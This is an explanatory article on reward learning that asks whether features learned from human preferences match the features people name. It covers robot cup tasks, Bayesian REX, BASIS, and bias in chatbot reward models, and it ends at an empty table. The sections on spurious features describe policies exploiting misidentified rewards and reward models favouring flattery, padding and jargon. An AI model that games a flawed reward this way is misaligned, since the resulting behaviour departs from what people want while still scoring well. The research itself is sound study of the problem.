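# Learning task features from human preferences, and whether they match the features people name

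## Reward features and what it means for them to match

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want it to do from their judgements or behaviour. The result is a reward function, which gives higher scores to behaviour that people like better. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to behave in ways that score well. Any reward function depends on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation or a behaviour, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop or the politeness of a reply. Engineers specified the features in older systems, but in many current ones a neural network forms them during training, and nobody has said what they are. Whether they match the features a person would name affects how far people can check the reward function, adjust it, or rely on it in a new setting.

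### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee across a table, passing near a laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) used this example to explain reward learning, and later papers have reused it. The person watching might care about three features: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop (more is better), the hand's height above the table (less is better, since a spill from lower down makes a smaller mess), and the cup's tilt from upright (less is better).

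None of these arrives ready-made from the robot's sensors. The raw material is a trajectory, a sequence of states that shows one piece of behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulate the cup task with trajectories of 21 snapshots, and each snapshot is a list of 109 numbers: joint configurations, positions of joints and objects, rotation matrices. A feature function takes one snapshot and returns one number, say the distance to the laptop. Adding up that number over the snapshots gives the feature's value for the whole trajectory. The simplest reward is then a weighted sum:

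R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, the Φs are the three feature values, and the θs are the user weights, which measure how much one person cares about each feature. The features in the sum form the feature basis. Two people can share a basis but have different weights. For example, someone with a waterproof keyboard would have a smaller θ₁.

In a made-up example, we measure distance and height in tens of centimetres and lean in tens of degrees, average each over the trajectory instead of summing, and use weights of 1, −0.5 and −2 respectively. Trajectory A averages 40 cm from the laptop, 20 cm above the table and a lean of 5 degrees, so its reward is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Trajectory B averages 20 cm, 10 cm and 2.5 degrees, so its reward is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

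A neural network replaces the hand-written functions with an embedding, which is the list of numbers it computes from a state, a trajectory or a text. If the network's last step is a weighted sum, as it often is, the formula above still holds, but the Φs are now the embedding's coordinates, which have no labels.

### From choices to rewards

A preference comparison is a human judgement about which of two behaviours is better. To get from such judgements to rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

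P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

For the two trajectories above, the difference in reward is 1, so the probability that the person picks the wide swing is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

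Training uses this formula in reverse, to infer rewards from people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and adjusted a reward network until its probabilities fitted the recorded choices. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption lowers the probability in the cup example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every probability at 0.95. Many of the reward models that companies use to train chatbots are based on the same formula, with two replies to a prompt in place of two clips.

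People can also show what they want, for instance by guiding the arm by hand, and here the usual assumption is that the demonstrator is noisily rational: the probability of demonstrating a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ)). Bayes' rule then turns a set of demonstrations into a probability for each possible setting of the weights. Settings gain probability if the demonstrated paths score better under them than the paths the person could have taken and didn't. If every demonstration keeps the cup level while the height wanders, the lean ends up with a heavy weight and the height with a light one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats this as the same kind of evidence as a comparison. A comparison is a choice between two options on display, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. (With only two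 options, the exponential formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.)

Good behaviour doesn't require the right weights, though. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes an expert who maximises a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It shows that its algorithm's behaviour will score close to the expert's on that reward, even though the algorithm may never recover the reward itself.

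### Written features and learned ones

"Known features" is the hardest part of that assumption to satisfy, because even experts can't list everything that might matter on a kitchen table. As the 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues explains, it would take an infinite set of basis functions to span every possible reward, and a designer's feature list is a finite subset of them. The robot can't learn to account for anything outside that subset, however flexible the function that combines the features. If nobody wrote a feature for the distance to the laptop, no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to avoid laptops in general. Worse, the algorithm will attribute the person's detours to whichever features it does have.

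So designers turned to neural networks. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) was an early step away from hand-selected features, though it noted an advantage of using them, that a reward defined on a fixed set of features transfers to any other scenario with the same features. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues used no hand-engineered features. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, from about an hour of human feedback.

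The drawback is ambiguity, which takes a lot of data to resolve. If the robot is shown one path that keeps the cup away from the laptop, a network can fit that path equally well by rewarding upright cups or curved paths. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 100 robotics papers and concluded that better alignment always takes human effort, though where that effort goes depends on the approach. Learning straight from raw observations takes large and varied task data. A feature set takes work to write and extend. An embedding trained without human labels needs a proxy task, such as reconstructing the camera image, and the designer has to hope that solving it brings out the right factors. Structure also hurts when it is wrong. In one comparison the review describes, features that people taught one at a time cut the error to a third of the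 error with raw states, but the advantage vanished when the taught features were noisy.

Language models have since begun to write some of the features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person objects that the robot might spill coffee on the laptop, and GPT-4o edits the feature set in response. It adds a distance-to-laptop feature as program code, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. These edits address three kinds of error in a feature set, namely missing features, superfluous features, and features at the wrong level of generality. On simulated navigation tasks that needed all three repairs, the method scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, compared with 0.69 for a method that can only add features. However, the method relies on the language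 model's common sense, which according to the paper fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The feature names are also the language model's guess at what the person meant.

### The representation alignment problem

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) had already described the trouble as one of misaligned abstractions. The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues turned that into a formal problem. The person evaluates a task through a representation φH, which in the running example consists of the three named features, and the robot has its own representation φR. The person's feedback depends on φH, while the learning algorithm interprets it as if it depended on φR. If the two differ, the algorithm may recover the wrong reward. The representation alignment problem is to find the φR that maximises

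ψ(φR, φH) = − min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀ φR(oR) − φH(oH)‖² − λ · dim(φR)

where oR and oH are what the robot and the person observe of the same states. F is a matrix, that is, a linear recipe for computing the human features from the robot's. The sum adds up the squared errors of the best such recipe over all possible state sequences, and the last term charges a small price λ for every coordinate in the robot's representation.

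The formula reflects four properties that Bobu and colleagues want in a good representation. First, it should capture everything relevant to the task, so that it can express the person's true objective. The error term measures this. Second, it should leave out what is irrelevant, so the formula adds a penalty for each coordinate. Third, recovering the human's representation should take little human time and effort. F therefore has to be linear, because an arbitrarily complex F could need a great many labels to fit. Fourth, the representation should be explainable. The formula has no separate term for this because they think it comes with almost no extra work once a translation exists, as the robot can then show people examples labelled with its current estimate of their features.

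Counting coordinates is a crude way to measure relevance. The pena​lty is the same for the distance to a bowl as for the distance to the laptop, and it is almost zero at λ = 0.0001, the value Bobu and colleagues used when they recomputed some earlier experiments. The formula also assumes that φH is known. The researchers supplied it as ground truth in those experiments, and the review gives no practical method for solving the maximisation. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) distinguishes between measuring alignment, bridging two representations and increasing their alignment, and ψ by itself does only the first.

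### Three questions about a match

The formula tests only whether the human features can be computed from the learned ones, which is just one of the things people mean when they ask whether the two match. In practice, researchers test this with a linear probe, a regression from the frozen embedding to a known feature. Suppose a network has learned the coordinates u = distance + height and v = distance − height, with lean as a third coordinate. The distance is (u + v)/2 and the height is (u − v)/2. The error is zero and there are three coordinates, so ψ gives this network the same score as one whose coordinates are the human features themselves. The reward is also the same, since distance − 0.5 × height equals 0.25u + 0.75v. Replacing features with mixtures of them and adjusting the weights to compensate is called a change of basis.

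A stricter test is whether each learned coordinate corresponds to one human feature, apart from order and scale, and u and v fail it. This becomes a problem when somebody wants to edit the reward. Suppose the owner buys a waterproof laptop and wants to switch off the laptop weight. Neither the weight on u nor the weight on v does that by itself. Setting the weight on u to zero leaves 0.75 × distance − 0.75 × height, which lowers the laptop weight by only a quarter and raises the penalty on height by half. This may not matter for planning one good path for the present owner, but it matters for anyone who has to read the reward, correct it, or explain it to the owner.

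The correspondence may not hold in new situations. The sum in ψ covers every possible state sequence, but any real test covers only a sample. If the laptop stood at the left edge of the table in every training scene, a coordinate that measures distance to the left edge will appear to match "distance to the laptop" one to one, with no error, until someone moves the laptop. Named features can fail in new situations too. "Distance to the laptop" works until a phone appears on the table, if the person meant distance to electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tests for this by changing the objects between five successive corrections. The comparison methods lost reward as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up spurious features and partly because they fitted the most recent scene.

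A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the mixtures u and v might work in every kitchen, while a coordinate that matches a named feature one-to-one might fail in a different room.

### Named features and the features behind choices

All of this assumes that a researcher can write down φH, but the features a person names may differ from the ones that drive their choices.

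One reason is attention. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention parameter β, so that a demonstration has probability proportional to exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …). When β for the laptop is near zero, every value of the laptop's weight θ fits the data equally well. A person who cares about the laptop but forgets it while keeping the cup level gives the same demonstration as a person who doesn't care. In their user study, 12 participants demonstrated the task on a real robot arm, after being told all the goals at the start and reminded of them before each condition. Even so, demonstrations without further guidance made the learned reward slightly worse, by 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, the reward improved by 0.021. Both effects and the sample are small, and the gain came with a learning rule that treated the new demonstrations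 mainly as evidence about the named feature. The evidence is also indirect, because steering an arm by hand is awkward whatever a person's priorities are. Still, knowing the goals was not enough to make these participants' behaviour reflect them.

Another reason is that people value some things only for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses choices that reflect a state's long-run value, but which the standard learning algorithm assumes reflect its immediate reward. The learned function then blends the two, and the paper proves for a small constructed example that even a slight blend can produce severe misalignment. How often real preference data resemble that example is an open question. In the kitchen, a person who only wants to keep the laptop dry might prefer clips in which the arm slows down before passing it. A network trained on those choices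 would learn speed as a feature. It would count as misaligned when tested against a list of only distance, height and angle, even though it predicts the person's choices correctly.

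## Learning features and reward at the same time

A network that learns to predict people's choices also learns features as a by-product. If its last step is a weighted sum, the reward of a state s is R(s) = w·φ(s), where the features φ(s) are the outputs of the last hidden layer and w is the vector of weights. Training adjusts φ and w together, solely to make the recorded choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

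That requirement is weak when the network has only one person's choices to fit. The network could fit all of them with a single feature, the reward itself (distance − 0.5 × height − 2 × lean), given a weight of 1. The loss doesn't depend on whether the layer has one coordinate or 64, or on whether any of them tracks the height of the cup.

### Freezing the last layer

An ordinary reward network gives one answer and no indication of how certain it is. Bayesian REX, the method Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, estimates this uncertainty for the final weights only. It first trains the whole network and then freezes everything except those weights, so the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer become fixed features. Bayes' rule then gives each possible weight vector a probability, depending on how well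 it predicts the rankings of a set of demonstrations. The algorithm samples from this distribution with a random walk. At each step, it changes the current weights slightly at random, rescales them to length 1, and moves to the new weights if they predict the rankings better, and sometimes if they don't.

Freezing the features makes this fast. A demonstration's feature totals stay the same when the weights change, so the network has to process each demonstration only once. Testing a new set of weights then takes only 64 multiplications per demonstration. With 66 pairwise rankings, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The older Bayesian approach has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward, and it took more than ten hours to produce a single sample.

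Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 recorded demonstrations by partly trained game-playing programs according to the true score, so the rankings contain no human error. New programs trained on the inferred rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they scored about 390 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

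An embedding trained only on these few rankings might fit them but miss features relevant to the true reward. Brown and colleagues therefore added four training tasks that need no human labels: predicting the player's action from two successive states, predicting the next state, predicting how much time separates two states, and reconstructing the screen. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the extra tasks raised the score from about 3,800–4,300 with rankings alone to 5,500–5,900. (The ranges cover two ways of picking a single reward from the distribution.) In Space Invaders, they lowered the score from around 1,400 or more to 1,120 or less. Training on the extra tasks without any rankings led to a score of 0 in Enduro, a racing game.

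None of the five objectives refers to a concept a person would use. A layer that predicts the next screen well may well contain the position of an enemy ship, but the loss doesn't reward putting that position in its own coordinate. Brown and colleagues plotted the 64 features next to game video. In Enduro, some features rose when the player overtook a car and others fell when a car overtook the player, which are the two events that change the score. In Breakout, many features seemed to track how much time had passed. These observations are suggestive, but nobody measured whether any coordinate corresponded to one named feature.

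There is better evidence that the embedding captured something relevant to the score. A person played Beam Rider in four ways for the same length of time, including moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. The learned reward ranked all four correctly, so it didn't simply reward activity.

However, the learned rewards tended to favour long games. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator times out and scores 0 points. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained game-playing programs. The problem was visible in the spread of the samples, where the idle policy's predicted reward was −1,557 at the 5th percentile. In Seaquest, the idle policy looked good even at the 5th percentile, so the researchers had to add a ranked example of idling to correct this.

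The samples express uncertainty only about the weights, with the features held fixed. If the embedding doesn't encode something that matters, every sample will leave it out, and their agreement will look like confidence. Brown and colleagues list well-trained features among the assumptions behind their safety bounds and leave detecting missing features to future work. The method also depends on how the network happened to scale each coordinate. If one coordinate is multiplied by ten, a weight of 0.5 on it has ten times the effect, so weight vectors of length 1 describe a different range of rewards.

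### Several people, one set of layers

Training on several people at once makes it harder for the network to rely on one fused feature. In multi-task training, everyone's reward passes through the same first layers, and each person or task has a separate output called a head. With linear heads, person i's reward is wᵢ·φ(s), where φ is the same for everyone. *Learning latent state representation for speeding up exploration* (2019) argues that the shared layers should learn what is important for predicting reward, regardless of the specific task. In that design, the shared output is narrower than the input, so it can't pass everything through.

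Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, say that such layers should retain everything that at least one training task needs. A new task can then use the representation if everything it needs was also needed by some training task. For a self-driving car, the layers would retain the positions of other cars but not their colour. They trained on rewards and demonstrations from earlier tasks, not human preferences. The resulting representations could double the speed of learning a new task compared with representations trained without task information.

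In the cup example, the laptop's owner has weights of 1, −0.5 and −2 for distance, height and lean. Suppose a housemate with a waterproof keyboard has weights of 0.2, −0.5 and −2. Their rewards differ by 0.8 × distance, so any layer that supports both must contain the distance in some form. Both people trade off height and lean at the same rate, so one coordinate for 0.5 × height + 2 × lean is enough to cover those two features. If a third person traded them off at a different rate, the network would have to retain height and lean separately. Even then, a layer whose three coordinates are the three people's complete rewards would fit perfectly.

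A mathematical analysis reached a similar result. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies a small network with a separate head for each task. One simulation used 25 tasks and eight input dimensions, with everything relevant to the tasks contained in a two-dimensional plane. During training, the weights of the network's four neurons shrank in the irrelevant directions and stayed large within the plane, where they spread out evenly. A version with one head for all the tasks failed to find the plane. Separate heads therefore helped the network find the relevant plane, but the neurons didn't line up with any particular pair of axes in it, such as the pair that human features would form.

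More people also means less data from each of them, if the total is fixed. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, trained a shared layer of seven coordinates on comparisons from 10, 25 or 50 simulated people who judged a robot arm. With 100 comparisons in total, each person in the largest group answered only two. In most cases the 10-person version was among the two best of these baselines, together with a network trained on one person who weighed all features equally. When the total rose to 300, the 25-person version caught up. All of them predicted new people's preferences less accurately than a method that asks about one feature at a time. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, met the same trade-off in a simulated grid world, where 10 people gave a better embedding than one person or 50, and the 50-person embedding was worse than a random one. (Researchers have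 since built shared bases for users of language models too.)

### Four written features and a learned one

Engineers can also write down the features they know and let a network learn what is missing. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried this on a simulated three-lane road. A human-driven car moves from the right lane to the middle one, and a participant says which of two paths a robot car should take. The reward is

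r = w₁ · lane + w₂ · speed + w₃ · heading + w₄ · avoidance + w₅ · g(x, d, θ, v)

The first four features are hand-coded. They measure how well the robot car stays in a lane, how close it is to the target speed, how straight it points down the road (the sine of its heading angle), and how well it avoids the other car. The fifth, g, is the output of a neural network whose inputs are the robot car's position across the road (x), distance from the other car (d), heading (θ) and speed (v).

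Training has two stages. The first estimates the weights of the hand-coded features from 100 comparisons per participant, using random-walk sampling much like Bayesian REX's. After each answer, the program picks two weight vectors that are both probable and far apart, computes a good path for each, and shows the two paths as the next question. Katz and colleagues chose this method over an existing one that selects the most informative question, because the existing method could leave people choosing between a car that crashes repeatedly and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. Realistic paths seemed more likely to reveal personal driving styles.

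In the second stage, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons learns g from the first 70 comparisons. Its output is limited to between −1 and 1 to keep it on a similar scale to the hand-coded features. Training applies the usual loss for comparisons to the whole sum, so it adjusts g to help the sum predict the answers. It also updates the weights, but only once every 20 passes through the data, because the first stage has already estimated most of them. The researchers repeated this training 40 times and selected the five networks that did best on the remaining 30 comparisons.

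Fifteen licensed drivers took part. Adding the learned feature improved the accuracy of predicting their answers for 14 of the 15, by between 2% and 21%, on a separate, shared set of 75 comparisons. The gains tended to be smallest for people whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted well, and the one participant with no gain had the highest accuracy to begin with. A second learned feature was redundant. The best paths for nearly all the participants were almost identical with only the hand-coded features, but differed from person to person with the learned feature. They remained safe for everyone except the participant whose accuracy hadn't improved.

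It is less clear what the network had learned. The hand-coded features already use all the quantities behind its four inputs, so it could only have learned new ways to score and combine those quantities, not new facts about the scene. Each path in the test was also optimal for some random weighting of the hand-coded features, so the test doesn't show how well g would evaluate other kinds of driving.

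Katz and colleagues tried to interpret g by changing one or two inputs while holding the others fixed. For the first participant, g peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead. A heat map showed that g also fell near the other car and off the road, and was highest just to the left of the other car, which they interpreted as a wish to keep up with traffic. The map was the same in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. When they added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, g became higher in front of the other car than behind it. This didn't happen for every participant.

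So g mixed heading, speed and collision avoidance, which all had their own hand-coded features. For some participants g favoured turning right, but the large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Looking at g alone would give the wrong idea of how these participants want a car to drive.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the total. Suppose the heading feature has a weight of 2 and g has a weight of 1. If we subtract the heading feature from g and raise its own weight to 3, every predicted choice stays the same. The limits on g's output restrict such changes but don't rule them out. The four hand-written features therefore stay readable, but their weights no longer measure how much the person cares about each one.

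### Successor features and BASIS

Demonstrations pose a further problem, because the reason for an action may lie several steps ahead. A robot arm may swing left now in order to avoid a laptop later. Successor features deal with this by predicting future features instead of future reward. For an action a in state s, the successor feature ψ is the expected sum of a feature from then on, with later steps counting for less:

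ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

Here φ₀ is the feature's value at the current step, φ₁ is its value one step later, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the cup's distance from the laptop over three remaining steps is 4, 3 and 2, then ψ is 4 + 2.7 + 1.62 = 8.32. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the long-run value of an action is the same weighted sum of successor features, w·ψ(s, a). We can keep ψ for another owner and change only w, as long as the robot's later behaviour stays the same.

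In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) built a method called BASIS on this idea. In the first phase, a program learns several practice tasks with known rewards by trial and error in one environment. The tasks share the features φ and successor features ψ, but each has its own weights. The features are trained only so that their weighted sum matches the reward received in each task. The successor features are trained to predict long-run reward and to agree with φ, so that the prediction at one step equals the current features plus the discounted prediction at the next.

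In the second phase, the program receives demonstrations of a new task without rewards. It starts w at the average of the practice weights and models the demonstrator as choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(w·ψ). It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions more probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ, which is now frozen. It has to adjust ψ because the demonstrator may behave differently from anything in the practice tasks.

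Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a fruit-picking grid world and two driving simulations. In the grid world, each practice task was to collect fruit of one colour (red, orange or green), and the demonstrator then collected 80% red and 20% orange. In the driving simulations, the demonstrator combined targets such as speed and following distance in a way that the practice tasks hadn't. BASIS predicted the demonstrator's rewards more accurately than three other methods in all three environments. In the grid world it did better with 100 demonstrations than the others did with 1,000, and in the highway simulation it needed only one demonstration.

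BASIS also came closest to the demonstrator's behaviour, using less than a third of the demonstrations that the best alternative needed. But in the grid world, after 10,000 demonstrations, it still earned 15 less than the demonstrator's reward of 40.

Removing either the practice tasks or the successor features made the results worse. But in the grid world and on the highway, successor features without practice still matched or beat the three other methods. Practice mattered more at the roundabout, the most complex of the three environments, where the version without it did poorly.

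The learned basis had 64 features in each environment, although rewards in the grid world depend on only three fruit colours. The reward criterion does not determine how the colours are spread over the 64 coordinates. In the published design, the feature network also receives the identity of the practice task as an input, which the researchers replace with zeros for the demonstrator. The features can therefore depend on the task as well as the scene.

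Human concepts entered BASIS through the choice of practice tasks. One task rewarded only red fruit, so its weighted sum of the 64 coordinates predicts the reward for red fruit. A person can interpret that sum even if they cannot interpret any single coordinate. If every practice task had rewarded a mixture of colours, the training error could have been just as low without an interpretable sum for any one colour. Abdulhai and colleagues say the method is limited by the need to design relevant practice tasks. In a kitchen, the designer would have to think of laptops and spills in advance, much as they would when writing the features by hand.

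## How learned features go wrong

Learned features can fail in four main ways. In the cup task, a network might reward something that merely accompanies the owner's approval, such as a slow arm. It might lack a feature for something the owner cares about, such as the distance to the laptop. It might use one coordinate for both distance and height because the two always changed together in the recordings. Or it might learn the wrong thing from the owner's demonstrations because the owner had a simplified picture of what the arm can do. These failures can occur together, but they have different causes, and a test that exposes one can miss another.

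### Spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with human approval in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Researchers call reliance on such a feature causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

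The researchers labelled the comparisons using each task's hand-written true reward, so the labels contained no human error. To get varied behaviour, they took a well-trained policy (a program that chooses the robot's actions) and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. In the largest dataset, 324 trajectories gave 52,326 pairs. The network's inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, along with distractors that play no part in it, such as the speed of the arm's joints.

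They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored each with both rewards. In the table, the first score in each cell is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
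| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the learned reward ranks the worse policy above the better one. Poor policy training can't explain this, since the policy did find behaviour that the learned reward scores highly. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has a low test error but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

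The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, states with a high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected its predictions there, because the speeds were moderate. But the arm can spin much faster than in the data, and then even a small weight can make speed affect the predicted reward more than the distance to the target does. Performance in Reacher improved almost linearly as the researchers removed distractors.

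Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading feature was a distorted version of a relevant one. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both decrease until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the signed difference keeps falling, so the robot moves the spoon past the patient's head.

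In Itch Scratching, the network failed even without distractors, and more data or a larger network didn't fix it. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a proper scratch had just happened. More data did help in a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The smallest dataset led to a misidentified reward, but the larger ones led to a reward roughly in line with the true one.

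Imperfect labelling made policies perform worse, while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated people who answer at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, give less weight to early moments, skip pairs in which both options are poor, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Fewer than 3% of the Bradley–Terry labels were wrong. The network trained on them predicted unseen pairs at least as accurately as one trained on perfect labels, but its policy was far worse. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a reward model, therefore doesn't detect this failure.

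One check that works better is a saliency map, which shows how much the learned reward changes with each input at each moment. In Feeding, the effect of moving the spoon forward should reverse once the spoon passes the mouth, but the map showed it staying almost constant. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with a metric called EPIC, which depends on the states used for the comparison. By this measure, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during their own training (0.164 against 0.130).

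EPIC needs the true reward, which is unavailable outside a simulation. Researchers can also train a classifier to distinguish the training states from the states the new policy visits. If it separates them easily, the policy has moved into states where the reward was never tested. The separation often increased when rewards went wrong, though not in every comparison. Using it as a penalty during training made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Fifty rounds of new comparisons on the policy's own behaviour didn't solve the problem either.

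Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for a remedy in the offline setting, where all comparisons come from a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid worlds with known spurious features. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, but the water would calm wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of training scenes but not in the test.

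IMPEC keeps a ranked list of recordings. It adds the recording whose place in the list would reveal most about the network's weights, and a person's comparisons determine that place. Each placement implies a comparison with every recording already on the list, so a few answers produce many training examples. In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC scored 17.7 on average over five runs, compared with 8.7 for standard training. Standard training sometimes learned the wrong goal altogether, so its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.8 compared with 2.0 for IMPEC.

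IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but there were only five runs each, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept label noise low, although one wrong placement in a ranking could create many wrong comparisons. In addition, people can only rank existing recordings. If the agent never stands still away from the goal in those recordings, no ranking will show that calm water is irrelevant.

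### Length and style in language models

Reward models for chatbots pick up spurious features from uneven training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two replies contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The researchers measured how reward models respond to such patterns by creating pairs of replies that differ mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote a reply to make it longer, then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions had the side effects of rewriting. They did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each, and three people voted on every pair. On average, the reward models' choices differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs,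 and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. The features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but −0.12 with people's choices.

How often the reward models disagreed with people varied by feature. They disagreed on only around 15% of the pairs for lists, because people liked lists too. For flattery, they disagreed on roughly 40% of the pairs, even though the models chose flattering replies about as often as people did. Similar overall rates can therefore hide disagreement about individual replies.

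Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on additional pairs in which the losing reply had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, mostly because of drops for jargon and vagueness, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reply with the unwanted feature lost in every new pair, even though the models had favoured lists no more than people did, and flattery slightly less.

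Newer reward models have had similar trouble with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each school maths question, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of about 171 words and with a padded version of the correct one, at about 477 words. Padding shouldn't affect how often the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised them and could rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

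Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They subtracted the average embedding of the concise correct answers from that of the padded ones to get a direction that represents padding. They then removed the component along that direction from each reply's embedding before the final scoring step. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between length and reward in the oldest model fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach also reduced the penalty on hedging.

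It was less suited to a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Rewards correlated with how typical a reply was of a given model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual models. The effect is weak, but it depends on the prompt and is hard to separate from content.

Simple counts can detect some of these biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) checks how rewards vary with the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Other tests use replies whose style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one benchmark in which the better reply always has the plainer style, and another that separately tests features such as length, assertiveness and appeals to authority.

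### Omitted features

A network can also fail because it has no access to something that matters. In another experiment on the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the features behind the true reward from the network, including what happened to the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4%. With all the relevant features visible, the rate was 97%. (That is well above the 60% in the table, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.)

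Omitting a feature from the reward network's input can cause the network to learn a spurious one. The robot didn't need to see the food to do the task, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. But the reward network needed it to fit people's comparisons correctly, and without it the network fit them using the inputs it had, including the angle of one joint. The problem was visible even on the training states, where the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the network had all the information.

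In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, leaving something the designer values out of the reward can do unlimited damage. In their example, a recommender system affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of their values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. The numbers below are made up for this example, and each attribute has a minimum value of zero.

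| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
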